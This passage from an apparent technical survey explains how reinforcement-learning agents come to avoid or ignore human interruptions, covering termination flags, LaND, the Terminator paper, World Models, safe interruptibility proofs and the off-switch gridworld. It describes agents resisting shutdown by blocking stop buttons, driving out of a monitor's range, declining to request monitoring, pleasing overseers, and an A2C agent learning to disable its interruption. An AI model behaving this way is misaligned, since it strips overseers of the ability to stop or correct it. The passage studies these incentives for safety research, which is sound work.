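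The gate described earlier ends half of all episodes on the direct route. If those ends are interruptions and the data record them as truncations, the predictor learns c = 1 at the gate. The direct route then scores 10 and the detour 9, so the planner takes the direct route rather than giving up reward to avoid being stopped. In the delivery robot example, only battery failures still count as ends, so the predicted probability of continuing in the kitchen rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the robot no longer has a reason to avoid the cook.

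Unlike shifting the rewards, setting c = 1 ensures that being stopped neither raises nor lowers the score, whether the robot is one step from its delivery or twelve.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how much the label matters for a model-free agent. They started with a policy that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft from demonstrations, and refined it while a simulated expert triggered an emergency stop whenever the agent did something clearly worse than the expert would have done. Normally the agent receives a reward of −1 for each stop. In one test they set this reward to zero, which should have left the policy unchanged, but still recorded the stops as terminations. The policy learned to avoid the stops anyway, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. They attribute this to the other terms of the agent's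 objective, which it can collect only while the episode lasts.

In their main method, Pronovost and colleagues record each stop as a truncation, with the target −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the expert stopped the agent and 0 otherwise. They use the explicit penalty to discourage stops, and the designer can change or remove it. If a stop were recorded as a termination, the agent would also lose V(s′), whose size depends on all the other reward it expects.

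### The agent is indifferent because its forecast is wrong

The robot at the gate ignores the interruption because its model predicts that the episode will continue. The planner estimates a return of 10 from the direct route, but the average is 5.5 if being stopped ends the robot's work. The detour would have earned 9. A designer may accept that loss to get a robot that doesn't avoid its stop button, but the same model is unsuitable for forecasting how many deliveries the robot will finish today.

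The agent also needs data to predict what would happen after a stop. Half the runs get through the gate, so the agent has seen what lies behind it. If people stopped the robot at the gate every time, the agent could only guess V(s′) from other places. Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping requires reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the start states so that the agent explores enough.

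Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of frequent random stops. With no random stops, 99% of landings succeeded. The rate fell to 92% when a run of normal length had an 80% chance of a random stop, and to 61% when the chance was 99%. They attribute the drop to the missing data on later states. The random stops also carried the penalty of 1, which may explain part of the drop.

In practice, stops are rarely random, and this can bias the model. Suppose a supervisor stops a drone whenever it is about to hit a wall. The data then contain few crashes, and the flights that continue near walls are mostly those that looked safe to the supervisor. A model trained on these flights with every stop recorded as a truncation may predict that flying close to walls is harmless. It attaches no reward or penalty to being stopped, but it also hasn't learned about the crashes that the stops prevented.

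The flag also controls only the continuation predictor and the value target. The part of the model that predicts states and rewards learns from whatever the agent records. Suppose recording goes on after the stop, and the robot stands still for 20 steps without reward before someone restarts it. The model can learn that half the runs through the gate lead to this halted state. At γ = 0.9, the halted state is worth 0.9²⁰ × 10 = 1.2, so the direct route scores

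1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1.2) = 6.0

The detour scores 9, and the robot avoids the gate again, although c is 1 throughout. To prevent this, the designer has to stop recording before the halt becomes visible or reduces the reward. Even a final image of a hand on the button could make the robot avoid the gate if the value network has learned to associate that image with low reward. Other methods can keep a halt from reducing the agent's total reward, such as giving back the reward it loses, but they require changing more than the label.

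### Ending the reward without ending the run

Conversely, a designer may want an event to count against the agent without ending the run. Setting the termination flag is a crude way to do this. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive without resets, shows that if a collision sets the flag, the learned value leaves out all reward after the first collision, even though the car drives on.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two decisions. Their agents receive a signal for each violation of a limit, such as too much force on a joint. A formula converts the violations at each step into a continuation probability α = exp(−λ × total violation), where λ sets the strictness. At λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 gives α = 0.82. In its simplest form, the value target is

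α[r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)]

Here d is 1 only if the environment really ended the episode. A fall that ends the run sets d to 1 and removes the future value. At a timeout d is 0, so the learner bootstraps. A violation lowers α, which reduces the credit for the current reward and all later ones, but the simulator does not reset. Milosevic and colleagues call one version of this "virtual termination", because the objective stops counting reward while the agent keeps acting and collecting data.

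They tested this version on three simulated humanoids. On the hardest one, which has 90 muscles, it best matched human walking after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an earlier specialised method. The best scores were similar, at 62.9% and 64.6%. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the separation from resets contributed. The agents are model-free, and α comes from a formula instead of a learned predictor.

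The bookkeeping would still suit a world model, which could predict falls and violations as separate outputs. A designer could log a stop press as another kind of event that changes neither α nor d, which amounts to recording a truncation. Milosevic and colleagues store the raw violation signals in the replay buffer and compute α only when they need a training target. If the buffer also stored the cause of every cutoff, the designer could later change how stop presses count and retrain the predictor on the old data.

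## Experiments with agents that predict being stopped

When the training data record a stop as a termination, a planner that expects further reward can raise its score by lowering the predicted chance of being stopped. The formula for the score doesn't specify how. The agent might do what its overseer wants, make itself harder to stop, or end up in situations where its model is wrong. Most experiments could have detected only some of these behaviors.

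### Three ways to lower the predicted chance

The delivery robot's planner gains 0.81 points when the predicted probability of continuing rises from 0.90 to 0.99. The robot can earn this gain acceptably by keeping out of the cook's way, so the cook has no reason to press its stop button. It can also block the stop by parking with the button against the wall or working where the cook can't see it. Or it can exploit a wrong prediction, for instance by turning its camera away from the white apron the predictor relies on.

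The score rises by the same amount in each case, but the consequences differ:

| What the robot does | Does the cook have a reason to stop it? | Does a stop occur? | Effect of the new data on the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves acceptably | No | No | Confirm the low prediction |
| Blocks the stop | Yes | No | Confirm the low prediction |
| Exploits a wrong prediction | Yes | Yes | Correct the prediction |

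Retraining on new data tends to remove wrong predictions, because the stops still happen and enter the replay buffer. It doesn't help when a robot prevents stops by covering its button, because the robot then collects long, uninterrupted episodes. An experimenter who only counts stops can't distinguish this robot from a well-behaved one, unless the set-up rules out interference with the button.

### A sidewalk robot that plans around its monitor

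In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) trained a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks while a person followed it with a remote control. When the robot hit an obstacle, drove into the street or entered a driveway, or was about to do so, the person switched off its autonomy (engineers call this a disengagement), steered the robot back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again.

The robot's model takes one camera image and a sequence of planned steering actions. An image network converts the image into the starting state of a recurrent network, which processes the planned actions one at a time and outputs the probability of a disengagement at each step. The model is in effect a continuation predictor that takes a whole plan as input, and it is much narrower than most world models because it doesn't predict future images or rewards.

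The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ (dₕ + α‖aₕ − g‖²)

Here dₕ is the predicted probability that the robot is disengaged at step h, aₕ is the planned steering action, g is the desired direction, and α sets how much the direction matters. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set α to zero, which left avoiding disengagement as the robot's only objective.

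During training, Kahn and colleagues treated a disengagement as permanent by filling any later steps in the training sequence with random actions and further disengagement labels. The output dₕ therefore estimates the probability that the robot has been stopped by step h, and the sum of these outputs over a plan equals the plan's length minus the expected number of steps driven with autonomy on. For example, if a path carries a 10% risk of being stopped at each of eight steps, the expected number of steps before a stop is 5.1 and the sum is about 2.9. Ranking plans by this sum gives the same order as a planner that receives a reward of 1 per step, doesn't discount, and has a terminal value of zero, so the risk of a stop always counts against a plan.

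The predicted probabilities were likely too high, because half the sequences in each training batch ended in a disengagement, far more than in ordinary driving. This does little harm when α is zero, since the planner only has to rank the paths. But at a junction, inflated probabilities could make the robot ignore its directions to avoid a small risk.

The dataset covered 17.4 km of sidewalk and contained 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 metres. The robot saved a data point every half metre, which gave 34,800 in all. The researchers then tested three methods on 2.3 km of sidewalk that was not in the data:

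| Method | Average distance between disengagements |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Imitation of earlier driving | 13.4 m |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | 2.0 m |

A third of LaND's runs went more than 50 metres, and one went more than 400. No run by either of the other methods reached 50 metres.

All three methods learned from the same dataset, but the imitation learner's training set left out everything within 2 metres of a disengagement, so it had examples of acceptable driving but none of what leads to a stop. The model-free learner did receive the stops, as a reward of −1 each, and still did worst. This is weak evidence for planning over model-free learning, because Kahn and colleagues could not replicate the competing methods exactly, and the model-free method was designed to collect fresh data with its own policy as it learned.

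In a further test, the researchers ran LaND on a new 1.3 km stretch, trained it on the data from that run, and tested it there again. The average distance between stops rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. The number of stops fell from about 13 to about 6, so a few chance events could have changed the result noticeably. The improvement may also be partly specific to that stretch, since the robot had just trained on it.

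LaND is a clear case of a planner that avoids predicted stops by behaving acceptably. The robot learned to stay out of driveways, even empty ones with no obstacle in them, only because people had stopped it there. Pictures of the planner's candidate paths show high predicted probabilities of a stop for paths that lead into obstacles, streets and driveways.

The set-up also limited the robot to changing its heading. It could not stand still, which might have been the easiest way to avoid a stop, and it could not touch the remote control. If it chose a path that the model wrongly predicted to be safe, the person stopped it, and the next round of training included that mistake. Kahn and colleagues recommend collecting data with LaND's own planner because the disengagements then come from that planner's errors.

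### A passenger with hidden preferences

The observer in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* stops the agent after a build-up of small faults, whose costs are hidden from the agent. If C is the recent total cost, the probability of being stopped at the next step is

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(b − C))

The constant b sets how tolerant the observer is of faults, and in these experiments it was 6. At that value, a faultless agent has a 0.25% chance of being stopped at each step. If each fault counts as 1, the chance is 12% after four recent faults and 50% after six.

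The practical algorithm, TermPG, learns the costs from past stops. The policy receives the predicted total cost as an extra input, so it can behave more carefully when the observer is likely to stop it soon. The value estimate uses 1 − ρ as its discount factor, which is the same as the continuation probability c, with T = 0.

The researchers tested TermPG in a driving game with five lanes, in which the agent earns reward by overtaking other cars. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the coins on the road, and the agent could learn this only from being stopped. In the other version, five people watched recorded driving, with a deliberately vague instruction to stop it when they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers trained a model on the resulting 512 examples of stops and used it to simulate the passenger.

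The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with standard deviations between 0.6 and 1.7:

| Method | Coin avoidance | Model of human stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy training | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Ordinary training plus a penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG without the learned discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG plus a penalty on the predicted cost | 6.0 | 11.8 |

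Removing the discount lowered the reward in both versions, although the policy still received the predicted cost as an input. The average also fell in all four simplified Atari games tested. The largest drop was in Breakout, from 8.2 to 0.5, where the observer disliked the paddle staying in certain places, such as the sides of the screen. This is probably because single stops are a noisy signal. If an action carries a 5% risk of being stopped, 19 out of 20 attempts give no sign of that risk, while a learned discount lowers the value estimate a little every time.

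The extra penalty on predicted cost gave by far the best result with the model of human stops, but it removed most of TermPG's advantage in coin avoidance. The researchers suggest tuning such penalties for each task.

TermPG improves its policy on real experience from the game rather than by planning, and it has a model of the observer but not of the road. Only the paper's theoretical algorithm uses a planner. It estimates rewards, transitions and costs from counts of what happened in each state, adjusts them in favour of actions it has seldom tried, and computes the best policy for the resulting model. With high probability, its average shortfall per episode roughly halves each time the number of episodes quadruples. The proof covers environments with a limited number of distinct states, and the paper does not test this algorithm on the driving game.

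The driving agent could lower the real risk of a stop only by driving differently, since no action in the game affects the passenger's ability to intervene. But it could learn to space out its faults instead of giving them up, which is not quite what the passenger wants. In the coin version, faults stop affecting the simulated passenger after 30 decisions, and the policy has a rough estimate of its accumulated cost. With b = 6, one more coin raises the risk per step from 0.25% to 0.67% for an agent with no recent faults, but from 12% to 27% for an agent with four.

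A further weakness of the version based on human stops is that a model trained on 512 examples replaced the people. A driving style that would annoy a person but that the model did not flag would count as a success in the game. The paper reports the reward the agents earned, but not whether real passengers would have let the trained agent keep driving.

The paper argues that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned goals, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true in the paper's theoretical setting, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a stopped agent gets 0. With negative rewards, the agent would gain by being stopped. The argument also doesn't account for the observer's goals. An agent that disabled the passenger's override would also survive longer and collect more reward.

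### Avoiding death only in the model

The best-known example of exploiting a wrong prediction is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can only move left or right to dodge them. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, up to a limit of 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The task's designers consider it solved at an average total reward of 750.

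The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, recurrent network learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the agent would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then chose actions using the current numbers and the recurrent network's internal state. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted those parameters to maximise survival time in imagined rollouts, so the controller was trained in imagination but did not plan.

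In some rollouts from early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. In others, it moved in a way that made fireballs vanish after they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of an agent exploiting a flaw in its world model.

Inside the model, the agent appears to block the stop by moving in ways that prevent the fireballs that would have killed it. But real monsters fire regardless of these movements, so the agent is only exploiting an error in the model. The error is in the predicted states and not necessarily in the death prediction, since an agent in a room without fireballs is safe.

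Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model more or less random with a setting called temperature. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each for 100 episodes in the real game:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent playing at random survived 210 steps in the game. At the lowest temperature, the controller came within 1% of the maximum survival time in the model but did no better than the random agent in the actual game.

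This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs because the controller didn't need to find a trick to survive. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The model generated only the most typical continuations, and these didn't include a monster starting to fire. All actions were therefore equally safe in the model, and training didn't reward the controller for dodging.

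Higher temperatures made fireballs more frequent and less predictable, and tricks that relied on the model's exact behaviour stopped working reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the model, because it had practised in a harder version. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the agent learned less, although its results in the game varied less between episodes. Some pessimism about ends therefore helped, but finding the best amount required tests in the real game.

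The controller never collected new data for its model, so nothing corrected the model errors it relied on. LaND's robot did go back to the sidewalk, where it was stopped when its model was wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber propose a similar loop for harder tasks, in which the agent plays the real game, adds the new episodes to the data, and retrains the model and the controller.

### Whether episode ends help model-based agents

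LaND and the Doom agent both depend on predicted ends, because they would have no objective without them. The evidence is more mixed on ordinary benchmarks, where the agent also earns reward for the task.

Many of the older benchmark results are weak evidence about learned predictions, because the agent was given the rule for ending an episode. *PC-MLP* (2021) uses tasks from a widely used 2019 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which "ET" in a task's name stands for early termination. In these tasks, the planner has direct access to the function that decides whether an episode is over, an assumption that *PC-MLP* describes as common among model-based agents of the time. Such a planner still has to predict whether the robot will fall, but it doesn't have to learn that a fall ends the episode. Wang and colleagues listed the early termination dilemma among the three main challenges for model-based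 reinforcement learning.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained three agents on the usual version of Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, and on a copy where the episode continues after a fall, with 30 training runs each. SAC, a model-free agent, earned about the same reward on both versions. So did ALM, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts in a latent space. MBPO, which adds imagined steps to SAC's training data, did much worse when falls didn't end episodes.

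One possible reason is that the rule changes the data. If a fall ends the episode, the robot spends most of its recorded time upright. Otherwise, much of the data comes from the robot lying on the floor, and the model has to learn how it moves there as well. Real episode ends would then help learning whether or not the agent avoids predicted ones.

Voelcker and colleagues also tested the version of Hopper in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots whose episodes always run for 1,000 steps. Neither ALM nor MBPO earned any reward on it. The lack of a rule that ends episodes early can't be the whole explanation, because ALM had coped without one on the other Hopper. This version also has an extra joint and a different reward. The planner TD-MPC2 is known to do well on it.

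*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extended the comparison to more robots. MBPO matched or beat SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym. It never did better than a random policy on 6 of 15 tasks from the Control Suite, though SAC learned them without imagined data. These results do not closely follow the termination rule. MBPO did fairly well with a walking robot in both collections, although only the Gym version ends after a fall. ALM, however, learned to walk in Gym but failed in the Control Suite.

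The models often predicted poorly. On the Control Suite's two Hopper tasks, the typical prediction error was larger than the quantity to be predicted. But even with a perfect model, MBPO did not reliably beat SAC, so better predictions alone would not have solved the problem.

More recent planners learn the termination rule themselves. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends other planners' models to predict terminations, following the design of TD-MPC2, but only for Gym tasks whose episodes can end early. This makes the comparison between planners fairer, but it does not isolate the effect of the prediction. Isolating it would require running the same planner with and without the predicted ends in its score, keeping the environment and value targets unchanged.

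### Models of the person who intervenes

A model that predicts only whether a stop will come can't distinguish between behaving acceptably and blocking the stop. A model of the person's reasons could. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, describe a person who watches a robot and takes over when this seems worth the effort. For a single action that the person would take instead, their formula is

P(intervention) = Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − k)

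Q_person is the value of the person's own action, Q_robot is the value of what the person expects the robot to do, and k is the effort of intervening. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference into a probability, which is 16% for a difference of −1, 50% for 0 and 84% for 1.

If the person's action is worth 2 more than the action they expect from the robot, and k = 1, the chance of an intervention is 84%. If the robot improves until its action is as good as the person's, and the person knows this, the chance falls to 16%. It also falls to 16% if the robot does not improve but k rises to 3, for instance because the robot has moved far away from the person. The same happens if the person wrongly comes to believe that the robot will act well. A planner that minimised this probability would value all three changes equally, although only the first makes the robot better at its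 task.

MILE avoids this problem because it does not plan to reduce interventions. During training, it uses the formula to infer what the person would have done, both when they intervened and when they didn't. The robot learns to act that way, and it can't influence k, which is fixed. When the robot runs, it uses only the trained policy. After 15 episodes of training data, MILE did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks. The simulated people intervened according to the same formula that MILE assumes, which probably helped it.

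In *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023) combine a planner with a model of a person. They extend the approach of the Terminator paper to people whose behaviour depends on a long history, and their practical algorithm builds on MuZero. They mention drivers who take over from an autonomous car as one application, but tested the algorithm on film recommendations.

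In one of their examples, a recommender system asks a user to rate items, and the user is more likely to answer when satisfied. Satisfaction rises when the system asks about an item the user likes and falls when it asks about one they dislike. A planner could therefore ask about a few favourites first so that the user keeps answering. An agent that a person can stop could similarly plan to keep that person willing to continue, either by earning their trust through good work or by pleasing them just enough to do something else without being stopped.

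Another approach is to train the overseer instead of changing the agent. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied a simulated car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one. They showed 160 participants sets of five recorded episodes, then asked them in which of two situations they would take over. An algorithm had scored the sets by how well they revealed the car's policy. Participants who watched a high-scoring set were better at identifying when they should take over.

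The car's policy was fixed, so it could not learn to avoid being stopped. In a pilot study for the same work, participants who had seen a collision in the recordings tended to associate the car with other collisions, even when its speed and lane changes did not match. If people also press stop mainly after dramatic events, a predictor trained on their decisions will learn about those events and may miss less noticeable faults.

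### A planner that can reach its own off-switch

None of these experiments gave a planner with a learned model an action that could affect its own off-switch. LaND's robot could only steer, and a person held the remote control. The driving agent could not reach its passenger. The 2026 spacecraft experiments by Pronovost and colleagues used a model-free agent, and a simulated expert triggered the stops. The agents avoided stops by behaving acceptably, but this is not evidence that they would have left an off-switch alone.

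The cost function in LaND gives a reason for doubt. Suppose the remote control has a limited range, and the robot can choose between two paths. On the first, it stays near the monitor and has a 10% risk of being stopped at each step. On the second, it has the same risk for two steps and then leaves the range, after which nobody can stop it. Over eight steps, the first path costs 2.9 and the second 1.4. The planner would choose the second path, even though its objective doesn't include the remote control.

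It could do so only if the model had learned that the robot isn't stopped when it is far from the person. In the real dataset, the person always walked nearby, so the model had no examples of a robot out of range. An agent that explores more widely, or that learns from the records of many robots, might collect such examples by accident. If a robot drove into the street while out of range, the data would contain no disengagement, and the model would learn that streets are safe when nobody is near.

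A test of whether planners avoid the stops they predict would need a stopping mechanism that the planner can affect, and training data in which it has sometimes done so. It would also need a control condition in which the same action has no effect on the mechanism. If the planner takes the action equally often in both conditions, the cause is something else, such as a shorter route or an error in the model. The off-switch gridworld gives learners without a world model this kind of choice by letting them press a button that disables their interruption.

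Kahn and colleagues suggest extending LaND so that the robot asks for a monitor only when it is uncertain, because constant monitoring is tedious and expensive. This would give the robot some influence over whether it is monitored. A robot that plans only to minimise disengagements would then have a reason not to ask, because nobody can disengage it when there is no monitor.

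## Safe interruptibility in learners without a model

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that some simple agents have no reason to press a button that disables their own interruption, even though interruptions reduce their reward. These agents learn values directly from experience, without a world model.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions changed what the robot learned, even though the designer's rewards were right for the task.

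### Interruptions as part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in its environment. For a while, a different policy picks the actions, and learning continues throughout. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(s), a number between 0 and 1, marks the situations that call for an interruption, for instance because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or has received a signal from a remote control.
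- θ (theta) limits the probability that the interruption takes effect.
- π_INT, the interruption policy, chooses the actions in the meantime. It might step back from the cliff or stop all motion.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s becomes

θI(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) π(a|s)

θ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the chance that someone presses it. With I = 1 and θ = 0.9, the agent obeys nine presses in ten.

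The agent has to ignore some presses because it needs to explore. Q-learning, the main algorithm in the paper, finds the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state. If the interruption policy always took over at the edge of the cliff, the agent would never find out what its own actions do there. θ therefore starts below 1 and grows towards it, while the agent's rate of random exploration, ε, shrinks towards 0. One suitable pair of schedules is

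ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

Here n is the number of visits to the state, and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 1 and four possible actions, ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9 on the hundredth visit, so the agent tries any given action with a probability of at least ¼ × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.25%. On the nth visit, this minimum is 1/(4n). These minimums sum to infinity over all visits, so the agent never permanently stops trying the action. If θ grew as 1 − 1/n instead, the sum would be finite and the proof would fail.

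The paper's other schedule, θ = 1 − c′/log t, depends on the total number of steps t. With c′ = 1, the agent still ignores 7% of presses after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for a button that guards against irreversible harm. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a stricter mechanism called a shield, which substitutes an action from a backup policy whenever the estimated risk is too high. If the risk estimates are accurate, the agent never tries the most dangerous actions, as intended, but this violates the exploration condition.

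### What the definition requires

Suppose the agent learns while people interrupt it. At any moment, one can compare the value of the best possible policy with the value of the agent's own policy, starting from the situation it has reached and assuming that no more interruptions will come. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between them shrinks to zero over time:

V_best − V_π → 0

This has to hold for any I and any interruption policy, with some sequence of θ that grows to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero. Both versions constrain only long-run behavior, so the agent can still behave badly early in training.

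An agent that earns as much reward as possible despite interruptions does not generally meet the definition of safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying, which is worth 1.8. It can instead earn 1 by moving to the second state, where it continues to earn 1 per step unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. The reward-maximising agent therefore stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted, and the value of its policy always remains 0.2 below that of the best uninterrupted policy.

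In AI policy, "interruptibility" has a wider meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it for the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, with mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. A safely interruptible learner might be able to tamper with its button, but it doesn't learn that tampering is worth the effort.

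### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that store a value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, each moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about one policy while the agent follows another, because its updates use the best available next action, whatever the agent does next. Murphy points out that it can therefore learn from any source of transitions, including old logs from a different system. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including any interruptions.

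Suppose the robot is at the gate again, with γ = 0.9 and a value of 10 for running forever, but now a person may override its action instead of ending the episode. At each step in the gateway, there is a 90% chance that the person makes the robot stand still, which earns nothing. Otherwise, the robot runs on.

In Q-learning, running on from the gateway is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and standing still for one step is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The target for the step into the gateway uses the larger of these values, so it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 whether or not an override follows. The detour is worth 9, so the robot takes the direct route. The overridden steps don't distort these estimates, because they are accurate examples of what follows from standing still.

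In Sarsa, the value of standing still accounts for the further overrides that are likely to follow, and it settles at 4.74. The target for entering the gateway is then 5.3 if an override follows and 10 if not, which averages 5.7. The robot takes the detour to avoid being held up.

Sarsa's estimate is more accurate. The Q-learning robot stands in the gateway for nine steps on average and earns a return of 5.7, while the detour would have earned 9. It is indifferent to the interruptions because its values leave them out, as they do when interruptions are recorded as truncations.

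Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, draws a′ from the agent's own policy even when the interruption policy chooses the action the agent takes. In the gateway, the agent's own policy would continue, so the target returns to 10.

The proofs for both algorithms assume finitely many states, each reachable from every other, as well as bounded rewards and a suitably shrinking learning rate. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised universal agent. They leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, in particular those that search directly for a good policy.

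### Several learners at once

An agent may also learn from interruptions of other agents. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes control of his car to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the small penalty for doing so reduces its reward less than the delays do. Adam can still take over, but he no longer dares to, even when there is snow on the road.

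The original definition is hard to apply here because the best policy for each car depends on what the other does, and the two may never settle on a pair of policies. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safe interruptibility by how the agents learn. The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every state, and how an experience changes their Q-values must not depend on θ.

Whether Q-learning meets the second condition depends on what each agent records. Suppose two robots earn 10 for lifting a crate together, while a robot working alone earns 6. A person makes the first robot stand still half the time. If the second robot records only its own actions, it finds that lifting earns 5 on average and learns to work alone. If it records both robots' actions, it stores 10 for lifting together and 0 for lifting while the other stands still, and neither value depends on how often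 the person intervenes.

For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that removing interrupted observations from the data restores safe interruptibility, provided that each agent can detect the interruptions. In the crate example, the second robot would then learn the correct value of 10. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that dropping interrupted histories is itself likely to bias what an agent learns, so this remedy is not safe in general.

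### When the interruption ends the episode

In all of these results, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's action, and the agent then continues from the next state. Many off-switches end the run instead. If the data record that end as a termination, the Q-learning target changes from r + γ max Q(s′, a′) to r, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The table shows the targets for the robot's step into the gateway:

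| What happens next | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| A person overrides the next action | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.3 |
| A person ends the episode (termination) | 1 | 1 |

If Q-learning starts from the correct estimate of 10 and has a learning rate of 0.1, an override leaves the estimate at 10, while a single termination lowers it to 9.1. If people end the episode 90% of the time, the estimate settles at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The detour is still worth 9, so the Q-learning robot now avoids the gate. Overrides don't change the estimate because Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions, but after a termination there are no next actions.

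Unlike an override, a termination changes the environment's rules, because the step into the gateway now usually leads to an absorbing state with no reward. Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the changed environment, which is to avoid being stopped.

If a press of the stop button is recorded as a truncation, the Q-learning target includes the estimated value of the next state, which it would omit if the press were recorded as a termination. This one flag in the data can therefore determine whether a Q-learner ignores the button or avoids it.

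Another approach still ends the episode at shutdown but changes the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds to be neutral about how long an episode lasts. A fully neutral agent brings about each available length with equal probability. The trained agents came close to this while remaining nearly as useful as possible. However, even a fully neutral agent can interfere with shutdown. If pressing a button is the only way to get a longer episode, the agent presses it half the time.

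### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of whether an agent will disable its own interruption. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal, and its path leads through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile. When it steps on the tile, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it makes the path longer. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 50, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

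The agent scores much higher on average if it presses the button. Suppose the direct path takes ten steps and pressing the button adds four. An agent that presses the button always scores 36, while one that doesn't scores 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30.

A separate performance score, which the agent never sees, counts reward only from episodes without an interruption. The direct path scores 40 and the button path 36, so the best agent by this measure ignores the button. Leike and colleagues call the score an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility. For example, it can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming.

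Two agents trained for a million steps each, with 20 runs per agent, and the worst quarter of the runs was discarded. A2C, an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, did not, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's result depended on two implementation details, the first being which action the program stores. During an interruption, the agent might choose to move left while the environment makes it move up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it stored "up". Had it stored "left", the agent would have learned that moving left from this tile often fails, as if that were a fact about the warehouse. In the gateway example, storing "run" for every forced standstill lowers Q-learning's value for the gateway from 10 to 5.3, which is also Sarsa's value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement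 Learning* (2026) recommends that an agent with a shield learn from the executed action.

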